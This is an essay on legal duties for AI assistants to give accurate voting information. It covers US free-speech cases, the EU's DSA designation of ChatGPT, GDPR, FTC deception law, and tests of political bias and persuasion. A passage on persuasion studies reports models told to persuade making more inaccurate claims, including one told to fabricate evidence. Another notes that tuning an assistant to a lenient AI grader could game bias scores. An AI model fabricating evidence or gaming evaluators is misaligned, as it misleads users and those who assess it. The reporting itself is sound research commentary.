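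The prosecution of Douglass Mackey tested a similar idea. In 2016, Mackey posted images telling Hillary Clinton's supporters that they could vote by text message. A trial judge rejected his First Amendment defence, and a jury convicted him of conspiring to deprive people of their right to vote. In 2025, an appeals court threw out the conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. In 2024, Meta's Llama 2 also falsely told testers that people could vote by text, but nobody at Meta intended to mislead them. *Mansky* therefore offers little support for punishing a developer for that kind of error.

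#### California's deepfake laws

States have had much less success with broader rules about election falsehoods. In 2024, California passed AB 2839, which banned knowingly distributing certain "materially deceptive" election content. The ban covered, for example, an altered video of a candidate saying something she never said, if the video was likely to harm her reputation or her chances of winning. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law.

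California defended its deepfake law in *Kohls v. Bonta* as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm. In August 2025, Judge Mendez struck the law down, finding that it "discriminates based on content, viewpoint, and speaker" (Mendez, 2025, quoted in Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional*, 2025). The law also let anyone who received content it covered sue for damages. According to AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, Mendez recognised that altered media raised a new question but didn't think AI justified abandoning established First Amendment principles.

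A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to police such content, but Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrode it. *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page from Kohls's lawyers at HLLI, reports that California appealed and that both sides had filed their main briefs by March 2026. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled.

The court in *Kohls* struck down AB 2839 even though the law required knowledge, so a knowledge requirement doesn't by itself save a law. But AB 2839 dealt with candidates' reputations and political satire, where officials who decide what is deceptive can easily favour one side. They have much less opportunity to do that under a rule about polling hours. *Kohls* is therefore a serious obstacle to a general duty of truth but only a minor one to a narrow ban on lies about voting.

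### Newspaper or broadcaster?

American courts have let the government demand more of broadcasters than of newspapers. *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969) arose after a Pennsylvania radio station refused free airtime to a writer attacked in one of its programmes. The Supreme Court upheld both the "fairness doctrine", which required stations to cover public issues and present opposing views, and rules that gave people a right to reply to personal attacks. The justices reasoned that because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, the government could make licence holders share theirs. Regulators abandoned the fairness doctrine in 1987, and Barthold calls the scarcity argument "poppycock".

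In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. Pat Tornillo, a candidate for the state legislature, wanted the *Herald* to print his response to its hostile editorials. His side argued that a few companies controlled the press and that hardly anyone could afford to start a newspaper. The justices took this argument seriously, but ruled against the law because it took space from editors and might discourage them from criticising candidates. They agreed that a responsible press was desirable, but wrote that "like many other virtues it cannot be legislated".

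An assistant is more like a newspaper than a broadcaster. It doesn't use a scarce public frequency or need a government licence, and a dissatisfied user can switch to another. Training a leading model is very expensive, but under *Tornillo*, high costs don't justify government control over content.

An assistant, unlike a newspaper, has no fixed number of pages. Adding a sentence about old addresses wouldn't push out other material or discourage anyone from criticising a candidate, so an accuracy duty would interfere with a developer less than Florida's law interfered with the *Herald*.

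Treating assistants as broadcasters would do little for accuracy. The fairness doctrine required stations to air opposing views, and a station could comply even if both views were wrong.

### When a state can require a disclosure

The government has more freedom to require factual disclosures in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees. This was true, but they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to mention those costs. The omission closely resembles the one in the Arizona answer, which also made a true statement but left out a condition people needed to know.

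The lawyer, however, was advertising his own services, while the assistant was describing Arizona's rules. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a company to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about the terms of its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unduly burdensome. Barthold argues that this lenient test should apply only to commercial transactions, but some judges have applied it more broadly.

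*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) concerned a California law that required licensed pregnancy clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* didn't apply, because the notice wasn't about the clinics' own services and abortion was a controversial topic.

Like that notice, a compulsory link to a state election website would make a private organisation direct people to the government. But most people wouldn't object to the address of an election office, and the link would concern the subject the user had asked about. In November 2025, a federal judge blocked a Colorado law that required social media companies to tell minors about the platforms' effects on health, finding that it likely violated the First Amendment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court*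 (2025). Those health effects are much more open to dispute than the address of an election website.

### Four possible rules

| Rule | Chance of surviving | Would it have helped the Arizona voter? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on knowingly false voting information | Very good | No |
| Required link to an official source | Fairly good | Perhaps, if she opened the link and read past the top entry |
| Negligence rule for procedural facts | Doubtful | Yes, if it covered omissions |
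| General duty of truth | Very poor | Yes, in theory |

Unfortunately, the rules most likely to survive would have helped her least.

A ban on knowing falsehoods comes first because of *Mansky*. Developers would rarely violate it, since they seldom know about a particular wrong answer before someone reports it. A state could try to extend the ban to a company that ignores a county official's correction. That company would know its assistant was misinforming people but might not intend to mislead them, and *Mansky* refers to intent.

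A link requirement would be legally safest if it applied only when an assistant answered a voting question and let the developer choose the surrounding wording. If a court refused to apply *Zauderer*, the state would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny, and the developer could argue that the state should advertise its own website instead.

The negligence rule is the hardest to predict. Tone lists courts that refused to impose a duty of care on the publishers of a nursing textbook, a metalsmithing book and, in *Winter*, a mushroom guide. The *Winter* judges wrote of "the gentle tug of the First Amendment". But those courts were deciding whether to create a duty themselves, and a legislature that created one might get more deference. The First Amendment also doesn't always require proof of a deliberate lie, since private people can sue for negligent defamation. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992),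 the Supreme Court recognised a compelling interest in protecting voters from confusion.

Barthold opposes any duty of care for AI services and calls it "a duty to censor". That phrase better describes a law requiring an assistant to avoid unpopular opinions than one requiring it to state the correct deadline. The more serious problem is showing that the duty is the least restrictive means of preventing errors. Arizona would have trouble proving that it needed to penalise developers while its own Secretary of State's website still listed deadlines from 2020. It would also have to explain why it couldn't just report errors to developers and ask for corrections. A court might well strike down a negligence rule for these reasons, especially one with large damages. A state would have a stronger case if a company had promised accurate voting information. The law professor Jane Bambauer, quoted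 in Tone, says courts treat general information as "buyer beware" unless the speaker offers some kind of warranty.

A general duty of truth would cover history, economics and candidates' records, where officials could use it against their opponents. In *Alvarez*, Justice Anthony Kennedy compared that power to the Ministry of Truth in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The broad duty to minimise careless speech that Wachter and colleagues propose would probably fail in the United States for the same reason.

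### The European balance

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects free expression and also refers to the speaker's "duties and responsibilities". A government can restrict speech if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues one of several listed aims and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights considers whether the restriction is proportionate. Unlike American courts, it doesn't begin with a strong presumption against content-based rules.

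False election claims still receive some protection. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the Court ruled for a man convicted of distributing, during an election campaign, a forged newspaper that reported the president's death. In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), it accepted that states may need fast procedures against false campaign information, but found that Polish courts had gone too far when they ordered a local candidate to apologise and stop distributing a critical booklet.

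These cases involved individuals taking part in political debate. A large company that misstates a registration deadline has a weaker free-speech claim, and the Convention separately requires states to hold free elections. A negligence rule limited to procedural facts, with moderate penalties, would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge in the European Court of Human Rights than in the US Supreme Court.

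## What do existing laws already require of assistants in civic matters?

No law in the European Union or the United States appears to require an assistant to answer a voter's question correctly. The closest is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires the largest online services to assess and reduce the risks they create for elections. The European Commission, which enforces those duties, extended them to ChatGPT on August 31, 2026.

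### How ChatGPT became a search engine

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, those with an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or about a tenth of its population. ChatGPT's search feature passed that threshold in 2025, with 120.4 million users according to OpenAI's published figures. A Commission spokesman said language models might fall under the DSA but needed analysis on a "case-by-case basis", according to GDN Online. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* reported that the Commission hoped to decide by the end of March 2026. The decision took five months longer.

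By then the figure was 159.1 million. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that this is OpenAI's own count, which the Commission published without endorsing the method. That count put ChatGPT between Microsoft's Bing, at 119 million, and Google Search, at 364 million, which had been the only very large search engines on the list. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page now gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 30, 2026, so ChatGPT would qualify even if OpenAI had overcounted by a wide margin.

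Reports differ on when the new duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". That matches the law, which counts the period from when the company receives the decision. OpenAI was therefore still preparing in early December 2026.

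#### Does a written answer count as a search result?

The *Digital Services Act* defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites". The results can come "in any format", as long as they contain information related to what the user asked for.

The words "any format" are the best argument for counting ChatGPT as a search engine, because they don't require results to be a list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, add that the preamble to the EU's AI Act describes almost exactly this product, a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single output. The preamble treats this as one way of providing a search engine. Some websites block OpenAI's software, but the phrase "in principle" allows for gaps, and Google doesn't index the whole web either.

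The main objection is that a language model is not an "intermediary" when it answers users. The DSA recognises three kinds of intermediary service, which transmit, temporarily copy or host information that users supply. Hacker and colleagues, cited by Lorente and Gardhouse, argued in 2023 that a language model does none of these things with its answers, because the user only requests the text and the model produces it.

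Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's answers don't meet the definition of hosting, but reply that it does host what users supply, including their prompts and "custom GPTs", versions of the assistant that paying users set up and can share. This argument technically works, but it is a little artificial because it brings ChatGPT under the law for storing a voter's question, when the risk to her comes from the answer. A simpler argument is that lawmakers clearly meant to cover search engines, never specified which kind of intermediary search engines were, and would have gained little by exempting a service that does the same job but answers in full sentences.

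The Commission's two-sentence public explanation notes that ChatGPT responds to users' prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies. No court had applied the definition to generative AI when Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for designation in February. OpenAI could still ask the EU courts to overturn the decision. Amazon and Zalando both challenged their designations, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

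### Which answers the designation covers

The 159.1 million people OpenAI counted used ChatGPT's search features. Many conversations never involve a search, and it is unclear whether the new duties apply to them. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) observes that the decision doesn't seem to separate the product's functions. It compares the decision to that on Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messaging.

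Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that ChatGPT searches the web for 46 percent of queries, which would leave more than half outside a narrow reading. They would cover all queries, arguing that a model's training resembles the way a search engine indexes pages. That stretches the definition too far, since a model that answers from its training alone hasn't searched any websites.

Under a narrow reading, OpenAI would have to consider the risk of a wrong answer when ChatGPT looked up a voter registration deadline, but might not have to when ChatGPT relied on old training data, even though such answers are more likely to be out of date. In de la Fuente and colleagues' test of American election questions, answers that cited no sources did badly.

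Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest a way around this. The DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and the chat function may be one. In its announcement, the Commission also claims the power to investigate related systems. A more direct argument is that ChatGPT itself determines when to search, so a failure to search when someone asks about a deadline is a fault in the design of the search service, however the rest of the product is classified.

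Most other assistants remain outside this part of the law, since ChatGPT was the first generative AI service the Commission designated. A voter who put the same question to Claude would have no comparable protection. The law does cover assistants built into services already on the list, such as Google's AI Overviews in Google Search and Grok on the social network X. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok and X's recommendation systems. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* advises companies whose assistants search the web to expect designation once they have enough users.

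### What OpenAI will have to do

Suppose a member state moves the deadline for requesting a postal ballot, and ChatGPT keeps giving the old date. The DSA requires OpenAI to look for problems like this and do something about them, though it doesn't make the answer itself illegal.

OpenAI must begin with a written risk assessment. The act, as published by the Council of the EU, requires the assessment to cover "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", along with risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, and to consider how the company's algorithms, policies and data practices contribute to each risk. OpenAI must repeat the assessment at least once a year and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on the risks. Slaughter and May, a law firm, expects that last requirement to be awkward for an AI company because models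 and features change so often.

The assessment must also take account of regional and linguistic differences, which could matter a lot for civic questions. In American tests, assistants gave worse answers in Spanish than in English. The EU has 24 official languages, so a company that tested its election answers only in English and German would find it hard to argue that its assessment was diligent.

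One voter receiving the wrong date wouldn't be a systemic risk. If most people who asked in that country received it, there would be a good argument that her wrong answer was part of one. The boundary is uncertain because, as the DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* notes, the act lists categories of systemic risk without defining the term.

OpenAI must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks it has found. The act's examples include testing and adapting algorithms, changing the interface, and giving users more information, and the company can choose among them. It might connect ChatGPT to the election authority's data, or have it search the web for every question about a deadline. Either would probably be enough. Because the duty concerns the company's process, OpenAI would not necessarily have broken the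 law if ChatGPT still gave some voters the old date.

#### Audits and data

Every year, independent auditors must check whether OpenAI has complied. The company must pay them and give them access to its data and premises, but their fee can't depend on the result. The auditors issue an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is either of the last two, they also recommend changes.

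The public has to wait longer. OpenAI must publish its risk assessment, its countermeasures and the audit within three months of receiving the audit report, and it may remove confidential material. If the first audit comes a year after the duties begin, the public might not be able to read any of this until spring 2028, when several generations of models will have been replaced.

Outside researchers could learn something sooner, because those vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. A wider group of researchers can get data that is already public on the service's interface, but this will be of limited use for studying an assistant, because most of its answers appear in private conversations. The vetted route is more promising because it could eventually help show how many real voters receive wrong answers, which nobody outside the companies can measure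 now. But it has started slowly. PPC Land reports that Germany's regulator received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that applicants withdrew six of them.

#### Fines

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for intentionally or negligently breaking these rules. It can fine a company up to 1 percent for giving investigators incorrect or misleading information.

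The most relevant precedent is the €200 million fine the Commission imposed on the online marketplace Temu in May 2026 for failing to assess the risks from illegal products on its site. It shows that a company can receive a large fine for a poor risk assessment without anyone having to prove what happened to a particular customer. The same approach would suit election errors, but the fine came two years after Temu's designation, while an election campaign lasts a few months.

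There is also reason to doubt that companies take the civic part of the exercise seriously. *From first to second iteration*, by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, reviewed the reports that large platforms published in November 2025 and found no substantive progress on civic discourse and elections since the year before. Companies are the first to assess their own risks, and they have little reason to look hard for errors that no one else has noticed.

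The DSA also allows users to seek compensation under national law for damage that a breach causes. A misinformed voter could in theory bring such a claim, but she would have to show that OpenAI had broken its duty to manage risks, that the breach caused the wrong answer she received, and that a court could put a value on her lost vote.

### The Commission's election guidelines

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) come closer than any other official text to describing an accuracy duty for assistants, though they are recommendations. They explain how very large platforms and search engines can reduce risks to elections. The Commission published them before the 2024 European Parliament elections, but they remain relevant to later ones.

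The guidelines acknowledge that generative AI can mislead voters by inventing information, even if nobody is trying to deceive them. For services that can produce such errors, the recommended measures include:

- basing election answers on reliable sources where possible, such as official information from electoral authorities
- making sure that references to outside sources don't misrepresent them
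- warning users about possible errors and pointing them to authoritative sources
- testing systems for election problems before releasing them, with outside experts as well as staff
- measuring the factual accuracy of answers about elections, monitoring it continually, and acting when necessary
- showing, where possible, the specific sources behind a written answer

Together these would address most of the failures researchers found in 2026. An assistant that drew on current official data would be less likely to give last year's deadline. A check for misrepresented sources would have caught the German overviews that falsely attributed a warning about the publisher to a law firm.

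Omissions are a harder case because the guidelines don't specify whether a company should count missing conditions as well as false statements. The answer to the Arizona voter would fail only if missing conditions counted.

They aren't binding, and they apply only as far as the measures are technically feasible. But the Commission will probably consider them when it reads OpenAI's first assessment, and a company that ignored them would need a good explanation of what it had done instead.

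### An intermediary that writes its own text

The designation seems to conflict with the Munich ruling of May 2026. The Commission treats ChatGPT as an intermediary, but the German court refused to treat Google's AI Overviews, a very similar product, as one. When deciding who was liable for their text, it held that the overviews were Google's own content.

The two decisions concern different questions. One part of the DSA protects intermediaries from liability for information that users supply. Another part requires them to take precautions, and according to the preamble, these duties are "independent from the question of liability". The preamble also explains that the protection doesn't cover information that comes from the provider itself. A company may therefore have to manage the risks of its service and also be liable for the text that the service generates.

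An online newspaper with a comments section is a publisher when it posts its own article and a host when it stores a reader's comment. It can be both because the law deals with each activity separately. ChatGPT likewise combines different activities when it stores a user's prompts, searches other people's websites, and writes its own answers.

The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper's articles and comments are easy to tell apart, while ChatGPT's searching and writing happen together. The civic risk comes almost entirely from the writing. A court could accept the whole Munich ruling and still uphold the designation, but only if it found that ChatGPT does enough intermediary work to count as an intermediary service. If it found otherwise, OpenAI would avoid the risk duties without gaining any protection from lawsuits.

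The Munich approach and the risk duties together serve voters better than either does alone. The Munich approach helps people whom an assistant defames, because they can identify the false statement and sue. The risk duties could help people who were misinformed and don't know it. OpenAI would be wrong to expect that accepting the label of search engine will protect it from defamation suits.

### The AI Act and data protection

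The EU's AI Act will require "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. These include AI intended to influence the outcome of an election or how people vote, so a tool designed to recommend a party might qualify. A general-purpose assistant that tells voters which documents to bring isn't intended to influence their vote, so the requirement doesn't cover it, even if it misinforms many people.

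The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble mentions harm to democratic processes among them. This could prompt a developer to consider errors about elections, but the duty applies to the model in general and doesn't set a standard for any answer. Burges Salmon warns that the AI Act and the DSA only partly overlap, so OpenAI may have to examine the same problem twice under different rules.

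The EU's General Data Protection Regulation comes closer to simply requiring accuracy. Organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. People can also demand that organisations correct false data about them. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb relied on the accuracy rule when it complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely told a Norwegian man he had murdered two of his children.

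A candidate could make the same argument if an assistant invented a criminal record for her. She wouldn't have to prove that the company was careless or that she had lost votes. But the rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it doesn't apply to a registration deadline or a list of acceptable identification. European law therefore gives a candidate a right to accurate statements about herself, but it gives voters no equivalent right to accurate information about how to vote.

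### Election rules in other countries

National election rules for AI have mostly dealt with campaigns and deception. In 2024 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court made campaigns label AI-generated material, banned deepfakes, and prohibited campaign chatbots from pretending to be a candidate or another real person. Those rules don't require the developer of a general-purpose assistant to give voters the correct polling hours.

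Shortly before the national election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots with profiles of imaginary voters. It found that the same two parties came first in more than half of the results, largely regardless of what the voter wanted. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and urged companies to stop their products from giving it, but imposed no penalty. The warning concerned advice, and declining to answer makes more sense for requests for advice than for questions about procedure.

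Like the DSA, Britain's Online Safety Act can apply to AI assistants. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 that an AI tool that searches several websites can count as a search service under the act. The resulting duties concern illegal content and material harmful to children. A wrong election date, which some of the Scottish answers in Demos's test contained, is neither, so a British voter who received one from an assistant could not rely on those duties.

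### The United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, the main federal law on misleading consumers, prohibits deceptive business practices. The FTC asks whether a statement or omission is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to her decision. That test covers half-truths, so it offers the Arizona voter more than defamation law does.

But the FTC normally applies the test to companies' claims about their products. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never having tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company settled for $193,000. A developer that advertised reliable voting information without checking it would run a similar risk, while one that promised nothing and warned users about mistakes would be much safer, even if its answers were worse.

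Section 5 therefore does more to deter companies from overstating what their assistants can do than to make the assistants accurate. It also leaves enforcement to the FTC, so a misinformed voter can't sue under it. State consumer laws often do let individuals sue, but most also focus on purchases. In 2024, Utah barred companies from blaming their generative AI as a defense against consumer-protection claims. This rules out the defense Air Canada tried, but it matters only when a company has broken some other rule.

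State election laws on AI mainly target deepfakes, and older laws punish people who knowingly spread false voting information. No state appears to require developers to give correct answers about voting. A bill introduced in New York in 2025 would have come closer by stopping companies from disclaiming liability when a chatbot's materially misleading or incorrect information caused financial loss or other demonstrable harm. A lost vote might well count as demonstrable harm, but a short delay at the polls probably would not.

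In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to limit state regulation of AI. It directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including those that require models to "alter their truthful outputs", and directed the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides laws that require such changes. It also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A separate order on political neutrality covers the AI that federal agencies buy.

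An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Congress can override state laws, and courts decide whether an existing federal statute already does. The argument from Section 5 also looks weak against a rule on voting procedures, because requiring an assistant to correct a wrong deadline doesn't alter a truthful output.

The Arizona answer would be more contentious because everything in it was true. A developer could claim that a law requiring the answer to mention old addresses would alter a truthful output. The FTC's approach to deception supports the opposite view, since the agency has long treated a true statement as misleading when it omits something people need to know.

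## Should an assistant also be politically even-handed?

An assistant can give only true answers and still favour one side. If a user asks whether voter identification laws are worth having, it might reply that impersonation at the polls is very rare and that some eligible citizens have no photo ID. Both statements are true, but the answer leaves out that most Americans support such laws and that studies have mostly found small effects on turnout. Kuenzler and Schmid (2025), in *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, call this kind of slant "communication bias" and point out that it doesn't require a false statement.

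Even-handedness means treating opposing political views with equal accuracy, depth and respect. Developers should aim for it, but it would make a poor legal duty. There is no agreed way to measure it, and a government that enforced it would be judging answers about itself and its opponents.

### When one side is wrong

Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that noncitizens' votes decided the 2020 presidential election, and another asks for one arguing that they didn't. If the assistant writes two equally confident essays, it treats the users alike but misinforms the first. If it instead corrects the first user and helps the second, it is accurate, but it might score lower on a test that compares how helpful the two replies are.

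Most of this conflict disappears if equal treatment means holding both claims to the same standard of evidence. An assistant that corrects one side more often isn't biased if that side makes more false claims. A better test than counting corrections would be whether the assistant is just as quick to correct a user who believes that rigged machines in Ohio won the 2004 election for George W. Bush.

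Even-handedness is harder when a question involves values. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a test in which the Washington Post asked AI models whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Only Google's Gemini offered an argument in favour, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* objects that balance on some topics amounts to treating facts or basic rights as matters of opinion.

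The objection is right about facts but less convincing about rights. People disagree about what rights require, and a developer that excluded every view it considered a violation of rights would be deciding many political questions for its users. An assistant discussing conquest could describe the economic argument for it and add that international law forbids acting on that argument.

### How much assistants can change people's minds

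Political slant in an assistant matters partly because conversations with AI can change people's views, as two large studies published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025 found.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group, the conversations moved opinion by 9.4 points on average across versions of the experiment. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.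 A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 percent of the change.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one told only to be persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point.

More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up evidence, it became less accurate and no more persuasive. A duty to be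 accurate would therefore remove the false claims but probably leave most of the persuasive power, since an assistant could still choose true facts that favour one side.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers by Vargiu and Nai (2025), reports that in the *Nature* study, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the favoured candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after roughly six minutes. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that argued for left-leaning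 ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

Lin and colleagues ran similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, and one on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The effect on views of the ballot measure reached double digits, probably because few people had firm opinions about it. Voters may be easiest to influence on the local races and ballot measures where they most need help.

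Newer models can be more persuasive than very skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite competitive debaters, paid them to research the issues and offered cash prizes. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

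In all these experiments, researchers told the models to persuade and paid people to take part. An ordinary assistant has no such instruction, and its user can end the conversation at any time. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), a Yale study, comes closer to everyday use. Its 1,912 American participants read summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and of 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries based on Wikipedia, and others read accurate ones by GPT-4o, which the researchers asked to write as a historian and teacher. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

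Readers of GPT-4o's ordinary summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia's readers, a small difference of about a seventh of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.14). There was no significant effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when each group was analyzed separately. Wikipedia isn't perfectly neutral either, so the study shows that a summary's framing can influence readers, but not which summary was slanted. The evidence for unintended influence is therefore much weaker than the evidence for deliberate persuasion, although a small shift in the same direction could still matter if it affected millions of people.

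### How developers define and test even-handedness

ChatGPT's default of objectivity means, according to OpenAI, that the model should not conceal relevant facts or viewpoints to nudge a user in a particular direction. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
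- covering one side when several legitimate views exist
- refusing a political question without good reason

The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from emotionally charged liberal to charged conservative. Another OpenAI model grades the answers. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's answers to users showed signs of political bias. That figure is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. At a billion answers a day, 0.01 percent would be 100,000.

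Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, compares Claude to a judge or civil servant who serves people with opposing views. Anthropic wants Claude to be balanced on contested questions but to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, which is a sensible way to handle the two election essays. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers that don't reveal a conservative or liberal identity. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values.

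Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request in a pair might ask for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy, and the other for an argument for Republican healthcare policy. A model scores well if it answers both with similar depth, engagement and evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* reported scores of 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6.

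A model can score well on this test even if each user gets a one-sided answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94 percent for even-handedness in the 2025 test but acknowledged opposing views in only 35 percent of its responses. Omitting them is reasonable when someone has asked for a persuasive essay, but each user sees only one of the two paired responses.

#### Why outside tests disagree

For its test, The Washington Post asked each model more than two dozen political questions, limited the answers to 30 words, and had a reporter record whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which researchers had six models produce about 148,000 texts, including analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 Swedish political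 issues. The researchers then compared the texts with the positions of Sweden's parties.

| Developer | Anthropic's 2025 test: even-handedness score | Schaul's 2026 test: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Chalmers University of Technology: place in Swedish politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 7% | Near the middle |
| xAI | 96% | 40% | Outlier on migration, crime and gender |
| Anthropic | 94–95% | 43% | Near the middle |
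| OpenAI | 89% | 80% | Near the middle, mostly neutral texts |

The tests covered different versions of the models and measured different things. Anthropic's test checks whether a model helps either side when asked, while the Post's shows which arguments a model includes when nobody has asked for a side. OpenAI couldn't reproduce the Post's results, and Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use Claude. Thirty words is very short for a question about the death penalty, but the limit doesn't fully explain the other models' results, because Gemini included both sides 93 percent of the time.

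The Swedish and American findings could both be right, because a text in the middle of Swedish politics might well be left of centre in the United States.

#### What the companies' tests miss

OpenAI's test excludes web search, so it can't detect bias in the choice of sources. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots and found that 48.2 percent cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels that address this problem, so it has an interest in the result, but anyone can check whether an answer disclosed who ran a site.

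The companies have also concentrated on American politics, and OpenAI began with questions in English. UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* describes a study in *Nature* that found chatbots gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. State-linked Chinese media in the training data can produce this effect, and the researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries. A model could therefore pass a test of even-handedness in English and still repeat a government's line to that government's citizens.

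Anthropic's test scores a single reply to a short prompt, so it doesn't cover users who argue back or assistants that remember earlier conversations. The Chalmers researchers also left these out, but they plan to study how a user's history changes the answers.

The companies rely on AI graders too. GPT-5 agreed with Claude's verdicts on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with the 85 percent agreement Anthropic found among human graders. But Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed replies that only called an issue complex instead of doing what the user had asked. A developer that tuned its assistant to score well with such a grader could end up with one that is equally unhelpful to users of every political view.

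### Can any assistant be neutral?

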